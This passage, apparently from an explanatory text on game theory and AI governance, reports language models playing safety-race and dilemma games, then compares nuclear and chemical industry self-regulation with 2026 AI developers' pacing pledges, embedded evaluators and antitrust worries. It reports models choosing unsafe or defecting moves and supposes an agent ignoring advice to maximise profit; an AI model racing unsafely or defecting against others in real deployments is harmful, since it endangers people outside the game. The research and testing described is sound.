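GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in how well its rival's last move predicted its next, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did. A designer who judged either model by only one of these measures would wrongly predict its response to some rules, such as one that made rivals' choices visible sooner.

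Claude Opus 5's average Unsafe rate of 33% also hides a sharp change. It was Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so the average implies that it was nearly always Safe at 60% too. Because both copies switched together, the effect of the rival's last move can't be separated from that of the risk level, which makes the move's weight in the table unclear. This pattern would give two players the highest expected payoff if both had to make the same choice throughout. At 10%, two Unsafe players can expect 61.2 each and two Safe players 59, while at the higher risks two Safe players do much better. Claude Opus 5 might not be as restrained against a different model, since it could rely on a copy of itself to make the same choice.

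The other models varied in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% at the lowest level to 54% at the highest.

People also varied more than any of the models. A program that sorted every race by its first five rounds found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. This matters when one unusual player can upset an equilibrium, because thousands of races between copies of one model may never include such a player.

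Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five firms, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Number of firms | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as firms were added. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe much more often here than in the two-firm races, but the number of rivals may not be the reason, because the payoffs also changed. When everyone plays Safe, each firm earns 1 per round with two firms and about 0.33 with three, but loses 0.2 with five. A cleaner test would keep those earnings the same regardless of the number of firms.

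With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano was Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. That looks like the fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the firm's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, and leaders were Unsafe 63% of the time compared with 50% for firms in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the firms already inclined to be Unsafe had become the leaders. The human experiment has the same difficulty.

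Descriptions of this kind had a far larger effect than position. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how often they played Unsafe. These results are not really comparable, because a person's attitude to risk is a trait, while a description given to an AI agent is close to an order. But anyone testing an agent needs to know how much a line in its instructions can change the result.

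It is unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always read a payoff from the table. But it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. So a model can recite the rules and make plausible choices without being able to follow the game. People have trouble too, and 27 of the 471 recruited for the original experiment could not take part because they failed the comprehension test five times. Nobody screened the seven models in this way.

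### Language models in high-stakes stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a wider range of games, told as stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same decision. The language model GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from MIT's catalogue of AI risks, then discarded those that were unrealistic or did not fit the intended game, leaving 1,535. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by type of game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26.

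Each model again played against itself, reading each side of a story separately and choosing for that side. The score is the share of stories in which the two choices led to the highest total payoff. Two of the games have not come up before. In pure coordination, the players only need to make the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option.

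| Game | Stories | Average score | Score from tossing coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 25% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 25% or more |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 25% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 50% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 25% |
| All | 1,535 | 61% | |

In the battle of the sexes, the models did no better than chance. Players have no way to tell from the game whose preference should win, so the low score reflects the lack of a signal or convention more than ill will. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average masks wide differences between models, from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

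The stag hunt results are more worrying for a designer. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome less often there (70%) than in the prisoner's dilemma, although joint cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 reached it only 31% of the time in the stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash was closer to the textbook prediction, with 18% in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the stag hunt. A remedy that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt would therefore probably work on Gemini 3 Flash, but might do little for the other two.

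The presentation of the game also affected how models played. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best total 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and reached an equilibrium 7.7 points more often. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, models played the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. There are at least two possible explanations. The stories may lead models to consider people outside the game, in which case the stated payoffs omit some of what influences their choices. Or the numbers may make the game resemble textbook problems whose answer is to defect. The scores can't show which explanation is right, but either way a test should present the game as the agent will encounter it at work.

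Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies, each in four wordings, on six models. All five raised the average score from 62%. A mediator helped most, adding 31 points, and plain contracts helped least, adding 3. Penalty contracts, messages between the players and side payments fell in between. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 stories, penalty contracts, mediators and side payments added 14 to 18 points, so the mediator's lead is not settled. Averaged over the remedies, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points and GPT-5 Mini only 4.

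These gains do not show that the remedies would work as game theory predicts. Each remedy was a passage added to the prompt, and no model gained or lost anything. The mediator, for example, only gave each player private advice, whereas the mediator of Monderer and Tennenholtz acts for the players. Such advice, like any correlated signal, cannot change a player's best move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yet the average score with the mediator was 93%, so the models fell short in only about 107 of the 1,535 stories. Even if all of those failures were in prisoner's dilemmas, the models still cooperated in at least 78% of such games. They seem to have followed the advice simply because it was given, and an agent with firm orders to maximize its owner's profit might not follow it.

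In chicken, two of the remedies made crashes more common. Both players went straight and crashed in 6% of the original stories, but in 38% when the prompt described a contract and in 26% when it described an exchange of messages. A model that had been told the other would swerve often decided to go straight. The theory predicts that trust can have this effect in chicken. An average over all six games would have hidden the increase in crashes.

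The models in the benchmark are older than the Claude models in the race experiment, and newer models may behave differently. The benchmark scores come from self-play, and scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other.

### What a trial can tell a designer

Trials are good at finding faults in a design. The race experiment exposed the weakness of an analysis with only two strategies, and the chicken stories showed that a promise can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Designers can find such faults without assuming that students, online recruits or language models resemble the people who will live under the rule.

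Estimating how a firm would respond is much harder. The people in the race had a few pounds at stake and decided alone within two minutes. A firm takes months, consults its lawyers and answers to its shareholders, who may be more consistent than one person or may each want something different. It can also do things the experiment doesn't allow, such as lobbying against the rule, hiding its test results, moving abroad or buying its rival. We have even less basis for drawing conclusions about states. A handful of governments with long memories of each other are not a random sample, and no experiment can reproduce a loss on the scale of a war.

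With deployed AI agents, the designer can test the same model that will do the work. But the results above depended on the instructions, the wording and the opponent. The designer should therefore test the agent with the prompt, tools and memory it will have in use, against other models, and again after every update. Swapping the order and names of the options would show whether the agent is responding to the payoffs or to how the options are presented. If the design includes a penalty, the test has to impose it, not just describe it.

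In a trial of the fine imposed on the two original firms, for example, players might get a new partner each round and face one of three expected fines.

| Expected fine | Game | Share of Fast choices if players care only about their own payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% |
| 1.5 | Chicken | 50% |
| 2.5 | No dilemma | 0% |

The 50% is the mixed equilibrium. Before each choice, the experimenter asks players what they would earn in each cell and what their partner is likely to do. Players who get the earnings wrong need a clearer rule rather than a larger fine. A player who gets them right and still plays Safe without a fine is giving up at least 1, so must value something missing from the table, perhaps the partner's payoff. A player who understands the fine of 2.5 and still plays Fast may resent the fine or want to beat the partner, and either motive could make the real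 fine too small.

A second set of players would face the same three fines but keep the same partners throughout. If they chose Safe more often than the first set when there was no fine, the prospect of meeting again would already be encouraging safe conduct, and the designer could ask whether the firms in question also expect to meet again. The experimenter should write down before the first round which results would count as a failure of the design.

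## Judge an arrangement already in force

Most arrangements start without a trial, but four questions help to judge one already in force. What does a member gain by breaking it? Who would notice, and how soon? What would the member lose once the breach was noticed? Who outside the group is harmed by the arrangement? The answers to the first three show whether keeping to the arrangement is a best response. The fourth matters because members can keep an agreement and still harm outsiders.

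### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. By the end of 1979 the companies that ran US nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect the plants, and all of the companies joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), reflects the industry's belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

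An operator could save money by skimping on training and maintenance, but it could not use the savings to take customers from another. Most operators were local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover approved costs through their prices. Greed, in the sense used for the two firms, was therefore small, and skimping also endangered the operator's own plant.

Part of the problem was ignorance. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. INPO could deal with this by circulating reports of faults, and it needed no penalties because every operator wanted to read them.

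INPO also sends teams, including some staff borrowed from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's grade. Inspections two years apart can still deter patient firms, as long as detection leads to a real loss.

For nuclear operators it can. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute to the damages after an accident too large for a plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. An operator with one of the roughly 95 reactors would pay only about 1% of the total, so this rule does little to deter a careless operator directly, but it gives all the others another reason to watch that operator and want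 it to improve.

Embarrassment alone was not always enough. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked there only after the regulator acted.

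The safety record since 1979 is good. In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had about one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every operator joined, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and shutdowns cost operators money, so they had a reason to avoid them even without INPO.

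Around 2000, about half the reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. This partly tested the arrangement, because it should have increased the gain from cutting corners. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at those plants, and by some measures it improved. Either the inspectors could cope with the stronger temptation, or running a plant safely was profitable anyway. But inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, down to a steel lining about a centimetre thick, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

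People who live near a plant bear much of the remaining danger, but they can't read INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold the ones it had received. Secrecy probably makes operators more candid with inspectors, but it also means the public has to rely on the NRC.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide was the plant's majority owner. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed every member to codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. At first the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

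Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic releases that US plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more harmful chemicals. They scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business, then compared members with nonmembers over time. Joining did not make firms improve faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly.

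Suppose an industry association runs a safety programme whose good name is worth 2 to each member firm, and following its codes costs a firm 1. If nobody checks, a member that ignores the codes keeps the 2 and saves the 1. If an auditor catches such a member with probability q and the association expels it, ignoring the codes is worth 2(1 − q) on average, while following them is worth 1. The auditor therefore has to catch at least half of the cheats for a firm to be at least as well off following the codes. If the association only sends the cheats a letter, they keep the full 2, so no rate of detection is high enough.

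A dirtier firm may value the good name more, at 3 for example, but need to spend 4 to follow the codes. It joins and changes nothing if there are no checks, but stays out if the checks are strict. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations in 2003 and found evidence of this. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms, but a forestry programme that could expel members did not.

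Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for such differences in who joins. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. The results may be compatible, because an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and attracts public attention, which gives the owner its own reasons to use what the programme teaches about preventing one. The owner has less reason to prevent a slow release, which mostly harms other people, who may never notice it.

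In the early 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. This made it more likely that someone would notice if a member ignored the codes. But certification changes a firm's best response only if the firm would lose more by failing than by complying. An auditor can also confirm that a firm has procedures for controlling emissions without measuring the emissions themselves.

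Certification could also lower members' average pollution without making any plant cleaner, if the dirtiest firms left. To find out whether certification worked, researchers have to follow the same plants before and after the change, including those whose owners quit, and compare them with similar plants that were never in the programme.

### What AI developers promised in 2026

AI developers have more to gain from defecting than nuclear operators did, because they compete for the same customers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone could soon fall behind.

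In February Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge could have left Anthropic Safe while its rivals were Fast. The new policy allows for a pause mainly when Anthropic is well ahead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model only a firm that is ahead can gain by slowing down alone. The pledge is now closer to what a self-interested firm would do anyway, so it is easier to believe but less valuable to everyone else.

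In July senior employees of several developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The letter shows that people inside the companies recognised the problem, but it did not bind the companies.

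*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

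Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival developers, expressed support too. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump rejected the idea.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by independent directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments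 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the directors meet by then as well.

The table applies the second and third questions to these promises and to some that followed in October and November.

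| Step | Who would notice a breach | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nobody, because it binds no company | Nothing |
| White House accord | The company's own auditor and directors | Embarrassment, and possibly action under existing law |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | The evaluators, who can publish | Embarrassment, and evidence that a court or regulator could use |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Few people outside the company | Embarrassment, and legal trouble if it misled investors |
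| OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits | Nobody named | Nothing named |
| Amodei's proposal for a law | Public agencies or licensed testers | They could block training or release |

Only the proposed law would clearly change a developer's best response, and it is not in force. The other arrangements are mostly statements of intent, though some could support a stronger one later.

### Evaluators, a delay and a proposed law

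Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may then say whether it thinks they were justified.

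These terms are almost the reverse of INPO's. INPO's reports are secret, but a bad one can cost an operator money, whereas anyone can read METR's reports and nobody has to act on them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this lack of enforcement as an objection to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties.

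Evaluators could still help rivals trust each other. If OpenAI knew from a reliable source that Anthropic was keeping to a limit, it could make its own restraint conditional on Anthropic's. This would require a common limit and evaluators in every company with similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, or a settled way to fund them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi says the companies have already fallen short of giving evaluators full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect.

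On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

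Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that the company decides when its own precautions are good enough. The critic still thinks some delay was real, because Anthropic had reported one in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to tell the truth about the delay, but it doesn't give Anthropic or anyone else a reason to delay again.

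The delay also doesn't show that Anthropic acted against its own interest. A company that expects theft may benefit from improving its security before it makes something more valuable. Anthropic also kept updating its existing products, releasing new versions of two models on 9 November. OpenAI released new models that month too (thezvi, *AI #196*). Since companies train models well before they release them, these releases don't show whether anyone's training has slowed.

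According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued on 30 November that a developer that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They suggested measuring progress with various tests and perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, and outsiders can't check the company's figures. The proposal leaves open who would verify the limits and what would happen to a developer that broke them.

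*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law instead, with five elements that include independent testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Diario TI reports that public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If every leading developer had to wait, none would lose ground to the others by waiting. A developer that ignored the rule could lose the right to sell its model, and that right would probably be worth more than a three-month lead.

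It is unclear whether such a law will pass. Baker Botts reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House task force is considering how to apply existing liability law. Either could give the voluntary promises some force. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might face a charge of deception, but only if the promise was specific enough for someone to prove the breach.

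### When restraint becomes a cartel

Cournot's two sellers gained 4 between them by agreeing to sell less, and their buyers lost 14. Some critics expect an agreement to slow AI to have the same effect. In September four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

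Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the existing exemptions for joint research protect it only in part. Good motives may not help. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and did not accept the society's defence that competing on price would lead to dangerous work.

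A pact about technology can harm people outside it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The agreement spared the carmakers a costly contest but harmed the people who breathed the fumes.

The law allows a company to slow down alone, but that can leave the company with the worst payoff, S. A promise to slow down if the others do would protect it, but the plaintiffs say that kind of agreement is illegal. Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make those talks legally possible.

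Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but less clearly true of limits on the pace of progress. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

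Others worry more about the effect on future competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies far more than established ones such as Anthropic. The head of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A waiting period that covers only the most capable models would mainly hold back the leaders, while audits and risk reports for every developer would cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one.

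The American Conservative also doubts that the evaluators are independent. It says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. Anthropic says instead that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up such work. Either way, an evaluator with so much business at stake may hesitate to publish bad news, just as an operator's own auditor might.

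The nuclear case is only partly reassuring on this point. INPO did not ask operators to produce less, and they produced more from each reactor, so customers could gain along with the operators. Slowing AI development, by contrast, delays something customers want. Suppose the public loses 10 units of benefit from the delay, and the chance of a disaster falls by one percentage point. The public then gains only if the disaster would do it more than 1,000 units of harm.

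The developers' support for a slowdown can't settle that calculation, because they would also support one that only saved them the cost of competing. It would be safer for someone who answers to the public to set the limit, and for the companies to share only the information needed to check compliance. The companies would have no reason to discuss prices or release dates. A newcomer that met the same standard should be free to enter the market.
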